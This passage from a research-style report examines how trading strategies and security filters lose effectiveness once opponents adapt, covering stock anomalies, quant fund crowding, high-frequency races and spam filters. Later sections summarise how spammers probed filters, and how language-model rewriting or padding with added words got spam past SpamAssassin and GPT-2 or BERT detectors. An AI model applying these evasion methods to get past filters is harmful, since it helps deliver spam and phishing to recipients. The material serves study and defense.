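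Earnings surprises are the one theme that researchers published early, with a well-known study appearing in 1984. But the four mined ratios in that group earned slightly more from 1981 to 2004 than before, and their returns fell by about 60 percent only after 2004. If publication were enough to erode a return, the decline should have come sooner. These ratios use annual accounts, though, while traders who follow earnings surprises usually work from quarterly reports, so the ratios only loosely match what those traders use.

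Chen and colleagues then tried to work out when the published predictors decayed. They used three alternative dates to split each predictor's history: the end of the original sample; the end of 2004, when high-speed internet had become widely available; and the date that best fitted that predictor's returns. The table gives average returns in basis points a month.

| Where the history is split | Average date | Before | After | Decline |
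|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the original sample | February 2000 | 72 | 37 | 49% |
| Spread of high-speed internet | December 2004 | 71 | 31 | 56% |
| Best-fitting date | March 2001 | 80 | 25 | 69% |

The last method necessarily shows the largest decline, because its date is chosen to separate high returns from low ones. Otherwise the three methods give similar results. The best-fitting dates were unrelated to when the samples ended, but this is at most weak evidence against overfitting and publication as explanations, because the returns are so noisy.

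A typical predictor's monthly return has a standard deviation of 350 basis points. The standard error of a five-year average is therefore 350 / √60, or about 45 basis points, which is more than the 35-point decline in the top row. Reducing the standard error to half of that decline would take 400 months, or 33 years, of returns after the split. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation in the conclusion of the latest version and say it makes publication effects hard to separate from changes in technology.

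### Evidence for a publication effect

Averaging over many predictors reduces the noise, and predictors published in different years can serve as controls for one another. McLean and Pontiff could therefore compare predictors within the same month, and they still found a fall of 53 percent after publication. The fall remained when they controlled for a steady time trend and for the time indicators that other researchers had used.

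A regression by Chen and colleagues seems to contradict this. Predictors that the original researchers had not attributed to risk lost 43 percent of their returns after the sample ended. With a separate term for all months after 2004, that loss shrank to 3 percent, and the months after 2004 accounted for a drop of 57 percentage points. Chen and Welch similarly write that returns were much smaller after 2005, whether or not an anomaly had been published by then.

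Neither regression establishes how much of the decline other traders cause. The 3 percent estimate has a standard error of 13 percentage points, so the true loss could be more than a quarter of the return. Because the average sample ended in 2000, most months after 2004 are also months after the sample, which leaves little data to separate a change after 2004 from a decline after the sample ended. McLean and Pontiff's monthly comparison accounts better for general changes, but it does not remove the effect of overfitting, because some of the unpublished predictors in any given month were still in their original sample periods, when luck was raising their returns.

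Chen and colleagues also used the newer collection to estimate the extra decline at publication directly. Again excluding predictors that researchers attributed to risk, they found that returns fell by 31 percent when the sample ended and by another 15 percentage points after publication. The 15-point drop is less than half of McLean and Pontiff's estimate of 32 points, but its standard error is 12 points, so the data are consistent with either no publication effect or one as large as theirs.

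What traders bought and sold is better evidence that they responded. McLean and Pontiff found that after a predictor was published, trading volume rose in the stocks it selected. Short selling also rose in stocks with low predicted returns, relative to those with high predicted returns. Overfitting would produce neither change, because a lucky result in old data gives nobody a reason to trade.

Publication also changed which other predictors a predictor's returns moved with. Before publication, its returns were correlated with those of other unpublished predictors. Afterward that correlation fell, and the correlation with already published predictors rose. McLean and Pontiff suggest that the same arbitrageurs were now trading all the published predictors, so their trades pushed the returns up and down together. A general increase in trading is a poor explanation, because it would not move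 a predictor from one group to the other just when it was published.

These changes are good evidence that some investors read the research and used it. They are little evidence of how much of the return those investors removed, because heavy trading in a stock can have a small effect on its average return. Most of this evidence is compatible with a publication effect of anywhere from nothing to about a third of the original return. The mined predictors, which are the closest thing to a control group, suggest an effect toward the low end of that range.

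### What a fair comparison requires

The estimates differ so much mainly because researchers subtract different things. The calculation has the same form each time:

effect of disclosure = decline after disclosure − decline in a comparable undisclosed case

McLean and Pontiff used each predictor's own record between the end of the sample and publication as the undisclosed case, which gives a difference of 58 − 26 = 32 percentage points. Using the mined predictors instead gives 47 − 49 = −2 percentage points, or practically nothing.

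The same calculation works for a safeguard. Suppose a spam filter catches 95 percent of junk mail, its rules leak, and a year later it catches 80 percent. If a similar filter whose rules stayed secret fell from 95 to 85 percent over the same year, ordinary drift and spammers' routine experiments could account for 10 of the 15 points lost, and the leak for only 5. Researchers who test jailbreak defenses can make a related comparison more directly, by testing the same model against both old attacks and attacks designed to beat the defense.

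A decline after disclosure is evidence that opponents adapted to what they learned only if it is larger than the decline in a comparable undisclosed case. Without such a case, there is no way to tell adaptation from luck or drift. The difference between the two declines can understate how much opponents adapt, because opponents in the undisclosed case may also learn by trial and error, as the second spam filter's opponents do.

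## Crowded strategies and races for the same trade

Researchers can measure decay from the date a strategy is published, but traders may keep adopting it for years afterward or discover it independently. The result is crowding, in which many traders hold similar positions because they follow similar strategies. Crowding can lower returns gradually, as each newcomer takes part of the profit. It can also cause a sudden loss if many traders have to sell at once. In August 2007, hedge funds that choose stocks by computer model (quant funds) seem to have suffered such a loss after their returns had declined gradually for years.

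### A simulated strategy, 1995 to 2007

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, could not see the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys the previous day's losers and sells short the previous day's winners. Its position in stock i on day t is

ω_it = −(R_i,t−1 − R_m,t−1) / N

where R_i,t−1 is the stock's return on the previous day, R_m,t−1 is the average return of all stocks that day, and N is the number of stocks. Suppose the average stock rose 1 percent yesterday. A stock that fell 2 percent is 3 points behind, so the strategy buys it. A stock that rose 4 percent is 3 points ahead, so the strategy sells the same amount of it short. The purchases and short sales add up to zero, which largely protects the strategy from movements of the whole market.

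The strategy makes money when prices bounce back. A stock often falls sharply because it has more sellers than buyers for a day, and anyone who buys it then gets a slightly better price. The strategy loses money when prices keep moving in the same direction, as when someone sells a large portfolio over several days. Khandani and Lo therefore used its losses to detect such sales.

The table gives their yearly figures. The leverage ratio in the last column is the total of a fund's purchased and shorted positions divided by its own capital.

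| Year | Average daily return | Leverage needed to match the 1998 return |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.38% | – |
| 1996 | 1.17% | – |
| 1997 | 0.88% | – |
| 1998 | 0.57% | 2.0 |
| 1999 | 0.44% | 2.6 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | 2.6 |
| 2001 | 0.31% | 3.6 |
| 2002 | 0.45% | 2.5 |
| 2003 | 0.21% | 5.5 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | 3.0 |
| 2005 | 0.26% | 4.4 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | 7.8 |
| 2007 (to August) | 0.13% | 9.0 |

No fund could have earned the early returns, because the daily 1.38 percent, or 345 percent a year, ignores the cost of trading almost 4,800 stocks every day. The trend is more informative than the level. The return halved about every 2.4 years between 1995 and 1998 and about every 4.2 years between 1998 and 2006, so the decay slowed, as it did for the published anomalies.

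Crowding is a plausible cause of the strategy's declining returns. At the start of 2007, the hedge funds in the two relevant categories of a commercial database managed more than $160 billion, and the average fund had grown from $62 million in 1994 to $229 million. But Khandani and Lo also mention other possible causes, including better trading technology, changes in how exchanges work and a long fall in the volatility of US stocks. Strategies like this one usually earn more when prices swing widely. Because they followed only one strategy and all these changes happened over the same years, they cannot tell from their data how much of the decline each one caused.

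The leverage column shows the calculated leverage a fund would have needed to keep earning 1998's return as the strategy weakened, not what funds borrowed. Khandani and Lo infer that many funds did borrow more, because their clients had come to expect high returns.

### The losses of August 2007

Some of the most successful quant funds reported record losses between Monday, August 6, and Thursday, August 9. The simulated strategy gained a little on Monday and then lost heavily over the next three days. Khandani and Lo also calculated its returns with leverage of 8 to 1, close to the ratio their table implies for 2006.

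| Date | Without extra leverage | With leverage of 8 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, August 6 | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The leveraged version lost just over a quarter of its capital in three days. This is within the range newspapers reported for real funds, which were down 5 to 30 percent for the month by the following week. Yet the S&P 500 index of large American companies rose on Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in stocks can't explain how the losses began.

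Khandani and Lo's explanation is that at least one large quant portfolio was being sold off in a hurry, perhaps because its owner needed cash to cover losses on mortgage investments. Closing its positions lowered the prices of stocks that similar funds owned and raised the prices of stocks they had sold short. Those funds then cut their own positions, and the losses spread.

Khandani and Lo call all of this a set of tentative hypotheses based on indirect evidence. They observed the market's movements and the growth of the funds in the database, and they calculated the simulated returns, but they did not observe a forced seller, the reason for the sale or the leverage of any fund.

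The pattern of returns supports their account. The losses were largest among medium-sized companies, which large funds probably preferred because the biggest companies offered little profit and the smallest were hard to trade. Most of the loss also reversed on Friday, which would not be expected if the strategy had stopped working for good. A leveraged fund that kept its positions all week would have lost less than 2 percent by Khandani and Lo's simple sum of daily returns, while one that sold on Thursday would have missed the rebound.

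The same strategy showed almost no strain in August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was nearing collapse. Stock strategies may have been less crowded then, or less leveraged. Fewer firms may also have run bond and stock strategies side by side, so that losses in one did not force sales in the other. Khandani and Lo think all three explanations may be partly right.

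A year later, in a second paper titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) examined records of individual trades and concluded that funds had begun selling in July and continued until the end of the year. They also found signs that market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell at any time, began withdrawing money on August 8. That left fewer buyers to absorb the sales, which would have made the price swings larger.

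### How a slow decline leads to a sudden loss

Leverage connects the two kinds of damage. As more traders use a strategy, each dollar invested in it earns less, and funds that want to keep their old returns have to borrow more. Borrowing hides the decline from clients, but it also forces a fund to sell more after a loss.

Suppose a fund has $100 million of capital, owns $400 million of stocks and has sold another $400 million short, for a leverage ratio of 8. If the stocks it owns fall by 1.25 percent and the ones it shorted rise by 1.25 percent, it loses $10 million. It still has $800 million of positions but only $90 million of capital, so its leverage ratio has risen to 8.9. To get back to 8, it has to close $80 million of positions.

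A fund with the same capital and a ratio of 2 would lose $2.5 million from the same price movements and have to close only $5 million of its positions. Four times the leverage therefore causes sixteen times the forced trading. To close its positions, a fund sells stocks that have just fallen and buys back stocks that have just risen, which moves prices further against every fund with similar holdings. Shleifer and Vishny described a similar spiral, driven by clients who withdraw their money.

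A strategy's average return gives little warning of such a loss. The simulated strategy was still profitable in 2007, and its returns resumed after the crisis. An analyst who saw only yearly averages would find a smooth decline and miss the week in which a leveraged fund might have collapsed.

In *Sophisticated Investors and Market Efficiency* (2009), the economist Jeremy Stein explained that traders don't stay out of crowded strategies because they often can't tell in real time how many others are using the same model. Some strategies have what Stein calls an anchor, an independent estimate of what the asset is worth. Shleifer and Vishny's bond trader, for instance, can see the gap between the London and Frankfurt prices, and he doesn't trade if others have already closed it.

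Momentum trading has no such anchor. A momentum trader bets that investors have not fully reacted to good news, but the rise in the stock may already reflect other momentum traders' purchases. Suppose that $10 billion of buying would bring the stock to its proper price, and each fund invests $1 billion because it expects nine others to do the same. If twenty funds buy, they push the price too high, and if only five buy, half the mispricing remains. The funds can't tell from the price which has happened.

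Stein added that each fund chooses its leverage without counting the harm its forced sales would do to others, so total leverage can be too high even if each fund's choice is sensible for itself. Khandani and Lo came to a similar view of what traders knew in 2007. In their first paper, they wrote that some industry professionals already knew what had happened, but in their second, they thought that even those directly involved may not have seen the wider picture.

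### Measuring crowding

Funds rarely reveal their positions, so analysts look for indirect signs of crowding. MSCI's *Unraveling Summer 2025's Quant Fund Wobble* (2025) describes a measure based on how stocks move together. MSCI, which sells stock indexes and risk models, takes the stocks in the top and bottom fifths for a trait such as momentum and removes the effects of the market and a few other common influences from their returns. It then averages the correlations between the remaining returns over 63 trading days. The correlation should be high if many funds buy and sell these stocks as a group, but news that affects all the stocks would also raise it.

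Acadian's *Misplaced Anxiety?*, published in 2026, looks for other signs of crowding. If many funds hold similar positions, the stocks they favor should become unusually expensive relative to those they avoid, heavy short selling should use up the shares available to borrow, and the managers' returns should become increasingly similar. Acadian found nothing alarming in any of these and concluded that concern about crowding among quant funds is overstated. It points out that strong returns and calm markets encouraged investment and borrowing before 2007, while in the 2020s markets have been more volatile and the standard strategies have struggled to beat the market.

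Acadian is an asset manager that invests this way, so it has an interest in reassuring clients. Its comparison of managers' returns covers only funds that do not sell short, but the worst losses in 2007 were among leveraged funds that sold short. Acadian acknowledges that hedge funds' leverage reached a historic high in 2025 and that crowding is hard to detect as it happens.

An earlier version of Lee's study treated any shortfall of the Sharpe ratio from the fitted decay curve as a sign of crowding. The September 2026 revision drops this interpretation. Lee calculated that even with purely random returns and no traders, a crash, defined as one of the worst 10 percent of months, would be 1.6 times as likely in months when the average return over the past 36 months was negative. The crash itself pulled down the average, so the apparent warning arrived in the same month as the loss and gave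 no information about the following month.

With real American data from 2015 to 2024, adding the shortfall made forecasts of the next month's crashes slightly worse on average. In Europe, Japan and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region, the results were too uncertain to show whether adding it helped or hurt. Lee's results undermine one measure of crowding, but they are not evidence that crowding is absent or harmless.

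Liu (2026) tested crowding more directly in *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, using 1,726 strategies that ten financial institutions sold to large investors. Before launch, each strategy had only a backtest, a record of what its rules would have earned on past data. The average annual return, adjusted for volatility, fell from 4.1 percent in the year before launch to 1.0 percent in the year after.

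Liu used the number of strategies of the same type launched in the same year, which ranged from 1 to 105, as a proxy for crowding. This number did not predict how much returns fell after six or twelve months. Conditions at launch mattered more. Strategies launched when their type had been doing unusually badly improved slightly on average, while those launched after the best periods lost around 4 percentage points. Institutions seem to launch strategies after a lucky run, which makes the later fall in returns look like decay.

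Liu did find one effect of crowding. In years with many launches, a strategy's backtested return better predicted its first six months of real returns. Liu attributes this to a brief erosion of profits as traders crowd in, but that explanation is odd, because the finding means that strategies with strong backtests held up better in crowded years. The number of launches is also a rough measure of crowding, since one large fund can crowd a strategy more than fifty small products can. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data.

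### The summers of 2025 and 2026

Quant funds lost money in both summers, in very different markets. MSCI cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that quant managers lost 4.2 percent between the start of June and late July 2025. The losses came steadily while US stocks rose about 8 percent in a calm market. Managers who pick stocks by their own judgment did not have similar losses.

MSCI found that the stocks short sellers had bet against most heavily rose in those weeks, while profitable companies lagged. Its correlation measure fell for several traits, including momentum and profitability, which suggests that some funds were closing crowded positions. MSCI had no data on what the funds held, and it sells the correlation measure. Anyone who had shorted weak companies would have lost money when those stocks rallied, even without crowding.

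In 2026 the losses were faster and more widespread. Mackenzie and Cooper's *AI selloff drives quant funds' worst performance since August* reports that quant funds' gains for the year shrank from 14.4 percent on June 22 to 10.8 percent in early July, a loss of about 3 percent in just over two weeks. Chipmakers' shares swung widely during this period. Stock pickers lost 2.2 percent over the same weeks, also on crowded technology trades.

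HedgeCo.Net's *Hedge Fund Stock Pickers Lost 2.9% in a Week as AI Trades Unwound* (2026) reports another sign that different kinds of funds held similar positions. From the Covid pandemic to the end of 2025, stock pickers, quant funds and multi-strategy funds never all lost more than 0.8 percent on the same day. In 2026, all three did on February 4, July 28 and October 15.

The 2025 losses look more like a problem with quant models, because other managers escaped them, while the 2026 losses look more like a shared bet on AI companies, which people and computers can both make. Acadian calls a shared bet crowded only when the positions are so large relative to the available buyers that a forced sale by some funds could spread to the rest. By that standard, neither summer resembled 2007, when the leveraged simulation lost more in a single day than quant funds did in either of these periods.

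### High-speed arbitrage

In some markets, traders race for a profit instead of sharing it. The economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied one such race in their 2015 paper *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. They compared two investments that track the S&P 500, a futures contract traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York. When the price of one jumps, the other takes a moment to follow. A trader fast enough can buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one before the gap closes.

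The typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the typical profit on each unit traded stayed near 0.08 index points. The number of opportunities rose and fell with market volatility and did not shrink as traders became faster.

In ordinary arbitrage, each purchase narrows the gap and leaves less for the next trader. In a race, the size of the prize depends on how far the first price has jumped, and the winner takes all that is available at the old price. A $100 gap is worth $100 to whoever arrives first, whether that takes 97 milliseconds or 7. Competition mainly changes who wins and how much they spend to be fast. In 2010 a company finished a cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and shortened the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Traders' profits after such expenses may well have fallen even though the prize did not shrink.

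Matteo Aquilina, Budish and Peter O'Neill measured these races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, published in 2022. They obtained every message sent to the London Stock Exchange over 43 days in 2015, including the orders that arrived too late. Most market data include only completed trades. Each of the largest companies' stocks had about one race a minute. The winner usually beat the next trader by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second).

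The average prize was only about half the smallest possible price change, but the races accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill estimated that such races are worth around $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Their data cover a single period, so the evidence that the prize held steady over time comes from the earlier study.

How long an opportunity lasts and how much it is worth are therefore separate measurements. Likewise, closing a loophole in a safeguard in an hour instead of a week reduces harm only if attackers accomplish less in that time. An attacker with automated tools might finish everything he intended within the hour.

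### AI and similar trading models

If funds train similar AI models on the same data, they may make the same trades at the same time. Meng and Chen (2026), in *AI-Driven Alpha Decay*, built a model of this and derived a half-life for trading signals:

h(φ) = ln 2 / (θ + δ(φ)), with δ(φ) = N × φ × ρ × a / λ(φ)

Here θ is the rate at which a mispricing fades without AI, and δ is the additional decay that AI trading causes. N is the number of institutions, φ is the share of them that use AI, ρ is the similarity of their signals, a is how aggressively they trade, and λ is how far an order moves the price.

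Meng and Chen set θ, the decay rate without AI, at 0.012 per month, which gives a half-life of 58 months. With 70 percent of institutions using AI and a similarity of 0.6, they put the half-life at 18 months. An 18-month half-life requires a total decay rate of about 0.0385 per month, so AI trading would account for more than two-thirds of the decay.

In the formula, a higher λ makes a mispricing last longer. This conflicts with the rest of the model, where a higher λ means that orders move prices further, which should make a mispricing disappear sooner. If λ multiplied the other terms instead of dividing them, wider use of AI would still shorten the half-life, but each additional user would add less to the decay rate than the one before, whereas in Meng and Chen's formula each adds more.

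It is also unclear whether this half-life measures the decay of a strategy. In the basic version of the model, new mispricings keep appearing at random, and h is the time each one takes to fade by half. If the use of AI stays constant, the strategy's average profit does too, so the strategy can outlast the individual opportunities it exploits, as in high-speed trading. Going from no AI to Meng and Chen's current level would cut that profit by about 69 percent, but the formula does not show how long this would take.

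Funds' positions might also become more alike because their forecasts improve. Acadian imagines one investor who knows the true prospects of every stock and many others who make unbiased but imprecise estimates. Their errors largely cancel out, so their combined positions resemble those of the fully informed investor. Using different software would not necessarily prevent this overlap.

Meng and Chen's evidence for the 18-month half-life comes from simulations. In one, institutions' portfolios become 42 percent more similar between 2013 and 2024. They matched the simulated portfolios to general features of real filings, but the increase comes from the simulation, not from data on what institutions held. In another, the typical quant fund's alpha falls from 3.6 to 1.0 percent a year. They calibrated that decline to a shortening of half-lives from about 60 months to about 18, so it can't confirm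 that half-lives shortened.

They attribute the pre-AI half-life of five to seven years to McLean and Pontiff, but McLean and Pontiff report no such estimate, and no single half-life fits their yearly figures. Both numbers in the supposed fall from 60 months to 18 are therefore assumptions, and the 18 months should not be used to estimate how fast strategies decay today.

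## Spam filters

Spammers have been adapting to filters since the late 1990s, and public archives preserve much of their spam. Researchers can therefore run an old filter on later spam and measure how much it still catches, much as McLean and Pontiff tracked predictors after publication.

### How a filter scores a message

A simple statistical filter, known as naive Bayes, counts how often each word occurs in known spam and in known legitimate mail. It turns the counts into a score:

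log [P(spam | message) / P(legitimate | message)] = log [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam. On the right, the first term reflects how common spam is overall, and the sum adds a contribution from each word. The method is naive because it treats words as if they occurred independently.

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so the first term is zero. "Free" appears in 20 percent of spam and 2 percent of legitimate mail, a ratio of 10, so it adds 2.3 to the score. "Meeting" appears in 1 percent of spam and 10 percent of legitimate mail, so it subtracts 2.3. If these are the only words that count, a message with just "free" has a 91 percent chance of being spam. A message with both words scores zero, which means a 50 percent chance.

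The threshold for blocking depends on how much worse it is to lose a good message than to deliver a bad one. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* considers a ratio of 9 for a filter whose mistakes are easy to repair and 999 for a much more cautious one. With a ratio of 9, the filter blocks any message whose odds of being spam are above 9 to 1. It blocks the first message, at 10 to 1, but delivers the second, which has the same sales pitch with one word added.

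The spammer has to know which word to add. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a test in which a sender added random words without feedback, and only 0.04 percent of the altered messages got through. A second attack, in which the sender learned which messages had arrived, worked but was impractical. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) presented efficient ways to learn enough about such a filter to defeat it. *Spam and the Ongoing Battle for the Inbox* (Goodman, Cormack and Heckerman, 2007) reports that spammers did something similar, opening accounts at Microsoft's Hotmail and sending themselves test messages until they understood how to beat the filter.

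### A game with costs on both sides

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modeled spam filtering as a game in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). In their experiments, the filter's operator gains 1 point for each correct decision, loses 1 for each spam message delivered, and loses 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message blocked. The spammer gains 20 points for each message that gets through and loses 1 for each word he adds. He looks for the changes that bring the message's spam score below the filter's threshold while losing the fewest points. If he would lose more than 20, he sends the message unaltered.

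An operator who foresees this can adjust the filter. For an incoming message x′, the filter no longer uses the ordinary probability that a spammer would write x′. It uses

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

where the sum runs over every original message x that the spammer would send as x′. An innocent-looking message becomes suspicious if it is a cheap disguise for an obvious piece of spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many of the 481 each filter missed when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10 points.

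| Spammer's method | Ordinary filter | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | – |
| Adding up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adding up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replacing up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter went from catching four-fifths of the spam to catching none. When the spammer could only add text, the adjusted filter recovered nearly all of that loss without blocking any legitimate mail. The adjusted filter had more trouble with synonyms, though they also helped the spammer less against the ordinary filter.

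These results depend on each side knowing the other's methods and costs. Lowd and Meek criticized the assumption that the attacker knows the filter perfectly. The assumption that the operator knows what each change costs the spammer is at least as strong, and Dalvi and colleagues concede that in practice both sides would have to guess.

They also let the two sides keep taking turns, and the contest never settled. The spammer padded his messages with innocent words until the retrained filter no longer treated those words as innocent. He then switched to other words, and the filter gradually came to treat the first set as innocent again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels. This is closer to Lo's picture of trading edges that fade and return than to exponential decay. But a round of the game has no fixed length in time, so estimates of speed have to come from records of real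 spam.

### How long a spamming technique lasts

The main evidence is *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques*, a 2006 study by Calton Pu and Steve Webb. They analyzed about 39,000 messages a month over the three years to early 2006, using SpamArchive, a public collection with many contributors. They identified techniques by running SpamAssassin, a free filter that checks each message against hundreds of rules. A rule might look for deliberate misspellings of "Viagra" or an impossible date. Each match adds points, and the filter usually treats a message as spam if the total exceeds 5.

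Pu and Webb calculated the monthly share of spam that matched each of 495 rules, then sorted the resulting curves into three groups. *Spam Construction Trends*, in which Irwin and Friedman repeated the study, reports that 236 techniques (48 percent) fell to zero or nearly zero during the period. Another 64 (13 percent) persisted, and 195 (39 percent) fluctuated or combined several trends.

If every technique that fluctuated counts as a survivor, slightly under half died out in three years, so the median survival time would be a little over three years from the start of the study. The estimate is crude because the techniques differed in age when the study began and some became common only later.

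Irwin and Friedman classed a similar share of techniques, 51 percent, as extinct in 169,274 messages from 2003 to 2007. But the two studies agree less than this suggests, because they used different criteria. Pu and Webb had not published their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which also counted techniques as extinct if they never appeared. They also found that 31 percent of techniques persisted, more than twice Pu and Webb's figure.

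Individual techniques could disappear much faster. In 2003, 5 percent of spam sent to Hotmail hid words by replacing letters with their numeric codes, which a mail program displays as ordinary letters. Legitimate senders rarely do this, so it was easy to detect. Spammers stopped soon after Hotmail and others began detecting it, and by 2004 the share was 0 percent. Over the same period, the share of spam that broke up words with invisible tags rose from 7 to 15 percent. That trick has many variants, some hard to detect.

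In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010) examined the filter's part in these changes by running six SpamAssassin releases, dated 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The rules introduced in each release except the newest matched less spam after the release date. The January 2007 release was the best match for over 65 percent of the spam sent in 2006 but for less than 30 percent of that sent in 2007.

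Spammers' reactions don't explain the whole fall, because developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and some of those tricks would have become rarer anyway. Similarly, some of a predictor's return disappears when the original sample ends. The well-known decline in spammers' use of HTML code to disguise words also began at the end of 2003, before SpamAssassin introduced rules against it in 2004. Other filters may have caused that decline, as Hotmail's seems to have done for the letter codes.

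### Why old techniques survive detection

Some techniques became more common after SpamAssassin started to detect them. For instance, illegal characters in the subject line appeared in 1 percent of spam before the rule's release and 5 percent afterward. One reason may be that a single match rarely adds enough points to block a message. A spammer can keep using a penalized technique if the rest of the message scores low.

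Many spammers may also be unable to change, or have no reason to. jmason.ie's *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) tracks a rule that recognized how certain bulk-mail programs marked the boundaries between parts of a message. The rule matched 17 percent of a large spam collection and no legitimate mail. Its code became public in May 2004, and it went out in a full release that September. Over those four months, it caught about as much spam as before. Its catch rate then declined slowly, but it was still catching a good portion of spam in May 2005. The post suggests that many spammers used pirated software and could not get updates, and that they cared less about SpamAssassin than about the filters at AOL, which had far more users to reach.

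Techniques also seem to last longer when they are hard to change. Calais Guerra and colleagues list ten techniques that persisted and ten that nearly vanished. Five of the persistent ones concern how the sending computer identifies itself to the receiving one, and none of the others do. Spammers often sent mail from hijacked home computers, which may have been hard to make look like proper mail servers. The techniques that nearly vanished include badly formed message IDs, which a programmer can fix in an afternoon, and subject lines in capitals, which fell from 13 to 1 percent of spam.

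### Fixed filters and retrained ones

A filter uses many clues, so it can lose several and still work. Martins da Cruz and Cormack (2009) used two people's mail to measure how much accuracy whole filters lost as their training data aged, in *Using old Spam and Ham Samples to Train Email Filters*. They trained a filter on one month of messages and tested it on a later month, with gaps of up to seven months for the first mailbox and about ten for the second. They measured error as the chance that the filter would rank a random legitimate message as more spam-like than a random piece of spam.

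In the first mailbox, the error rose from 0.02 percent with fresh training data to 0.2 percent when the data were six months old, and was 0.1 percent at seven months. Even at 0.2 percent, the filter ranked 998 of every 1,000 pairs correctly. In the second mailbox, the error rose from about 0.015 to 0.025 percent, which is within the margin of error. Message bodies went out of date faster than technical headers, and Martins da Cruz and Cormack suggest that spammers changed their wording more than their delivery networks.

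No spammer had a reason to study this filter, so the experiment mostly measured drift, along with changes that spammers made to beat other filters. At Hotmail, by contrast, Goodman and colleagues write that some new techniques worked well on years of past mail, yet spammers had adapted within a week of deployment. They do not report how much protection Hotmail lost in that week. They also found that filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on mail only a few weeks old, so the evidence on untargeted filters is mixed. Still, the gap between a week and most of a year suggests that a fixed filter's lifetime depends heavily on whether anyone is trying to beat it.

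Large providers avoid the problem by retraining their filters. Microsoft trained its first filter on mail that 20 users had labeled by hand, then did not update it for many months. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message they had received, and engineers could train a new filter on a million messages in about an hour. These labels arrive quickly, whereas a bank may wait weeks to learn that a payment was fraudulent.

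Providers also score the sender. An address that has sent a lot of spam gets a bad reputation, and the provider can refuse its mail regardless of its content. Nick Feamster, then at Georgia Tech, argued in 2006 that content filters were losing because spammers could change their wording more easily than engineers could build filters, and that network properties were harder to change. But changing them was still fairly easy. Most blacklists were updated hourly, so some spammers sent tens of millions of messages from one address within the hour and then moved to another. Goodman and colleagues cite one operator who rented out hijacked computers for $3 a month each.

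A filter updated this way can stay equally effective even as each of its rules decays. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, found no substantial change in SpamAssassin's effectiveness over two years while both the filter and the spam evolved. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe* reports that Gmail now blocks more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, including nearly 10 million spam messages a minute. If both figures describe the same mail, up to 10,000 unwanted messages a minute still get through.

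Google's Workspace security whitepaper reports that 63 percent of the malicious documents Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next, though it doesn't date the figure. A filter that recognized only yesterday's files would miss most of today's, but one that looked for more general features might not. The 63 percent figure is a clue to how long one version of Gmail's filter would last, which Google's success rate doesn't show.

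### Spam written by language models

Language models have made it much easier to reword a message. *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), from the email security company Barracuda, describes a study of malicious and unsolicited email from February 2022 to April 2025. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago worked with Barracuda to train detectors for machine-written text, and estimated that models wrote 51 percent of spam by April 2025. The lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to improve the quality of their emails and had not changed their strategies. The 51 percent figure is an estimate of how much spam models write, not of how much of it gets past filters.

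Most tests that hold the filter fixed show a large drop in its accuracy. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite spam and ran the results through SpamAssassin. The filter passed up to 73.7 percent of the rewritten messages as legitimate. Replacing words from a dictionary got at most 0.4 percent through. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) cites similar work on phishing, email that tries to trick people into giving up passwords or money. In that work, rephrasing by a language model substantially reduced the accuracy of Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial product Proofpoint.

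Spam can also get past filters built on language models. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) tested fixed filters based on two older models, GPT-2 and BERT. Adding words to the spam, the same trick that defeated naive Bayes two decades earlier, got all of it through in some settings.

*A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) reports a counterexample. Its detector was trained only on older phishing and ordinary mail, yet it reached an F1 score of 91 percent on 333 phishing emails written by a language model. F1 combines the share of phishing that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. So old training data can be enough even when a model writes the message. The emails may not have been designed to evade a detector, which could explain why this one did so much better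 than the filters in the other studies.

All of these tests show how much protection a fixed filter can lose when spam changes, but not how quickly, which depends on how soon spammers adopt the new method. The rise to 51 percent took less than two and a half years from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Defenders adopted language models over the same period. Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, credits a new model with blocking 20 percent more spam and reviewing 1,000 times more user reports each day.

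### What evasion is worth to a spammer

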